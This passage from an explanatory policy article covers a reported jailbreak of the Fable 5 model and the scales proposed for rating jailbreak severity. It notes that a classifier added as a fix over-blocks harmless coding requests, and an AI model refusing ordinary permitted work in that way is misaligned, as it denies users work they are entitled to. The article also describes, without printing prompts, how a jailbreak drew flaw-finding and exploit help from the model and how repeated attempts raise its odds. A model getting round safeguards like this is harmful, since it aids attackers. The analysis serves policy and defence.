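The 99% figure applies to a known technique and doesn't show how often a modified version would work. Even with the original technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Protection would then depend on whether the resulting replies are of little use, as Anthropic claims, and whether its monitoring detects the repeated attempts.

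The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about excessive blocking when the model first came out. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worth the extra blocking.

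When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the fix did little to keep those results from an attacker. Its benefit would be to stop the technique from finding flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but neither the Amazon report nor Anthropic's tests showed that the technique could find such flaws.

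The government allowed Fable 5 to return even though Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks, so in practice it did not require guardrails that nobody can circumvent. Bove reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but that doesn't establish what standard the model had met.

### Four criteria for severity

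Anthropic proposed a common scale so that developers and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that covers only cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

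Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level. They can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. The table applies the criteria to the technique in the Amazon report. The last column is an unofficial estimate based on the public accounts.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The reported technique |
|---|---|---|
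| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, if weaker models can produce the same results |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Unclear. Anthropic's account suggests simple prompting, but only one flaw led to exploit code. |
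| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low if its finders kept it confidential. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. |

If the first score is zero, the draft skips the last three rows and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. By this standard, Anthropic's tests would settle the dispute in its favour.

The government could still object that these tests covered only the flaws the Amazon researchers found. A technique that produces routine results on one program might produce something new on another. To show that the capability gain was zero, someone would have to use the technique on problems that no weaker model can solve, and compare Fable 5's performance with and without its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published account doesn't describe such a comparison.

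The score also depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But it means one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity of jailbreaks in other developers' models. If an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model for less than $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little, even though attackers are better equipped than before. A government worried about the total danger would need to track both the baseline and the gain over it.

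### From Anthropic's draft to an industry standard

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) called Anthropic's July draft strikingly similar but found no confirmation that the framework was developed from it. CNAS had proposed its own four criteria in June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The table compares the three proposals.

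| Question | Anthropic, July | Frontier Model Forum, November | CNAS, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does the technique work? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easily can someone use it? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No direct equivalent |
| How easily can someone obtain it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
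| Does it work in long conversations and tasks with tools? | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |

The forum scores each criterion from zero to three, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the rating up or down. Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero, but through their usual policies and security ratings. The technique in the Amazon report would probably score zero for capability gain under the forum's criteria too, if Anthropic's test results are right.

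The framework was still provisional in early December. The forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers only cyberattacks, so there is no equivalent scale for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. The framework also doesn't by itself change who scores jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

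As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a different standard for jailbreaks or to have made a formal rule requiring guardrails that nobody can circumvent. CNAS had urged the US government to have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, and match the response to their severity.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, states that there is still "no common measuring stick" for dangerous AI. It would require federal agencies and national laboratories to publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months, similar to those that already exist for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. These levels would grade models, whereas the forum's scale grades individual jailbreaks, so regulators would still need a way to decide whether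 a particular jailbreak is serious enough to take a model offline.
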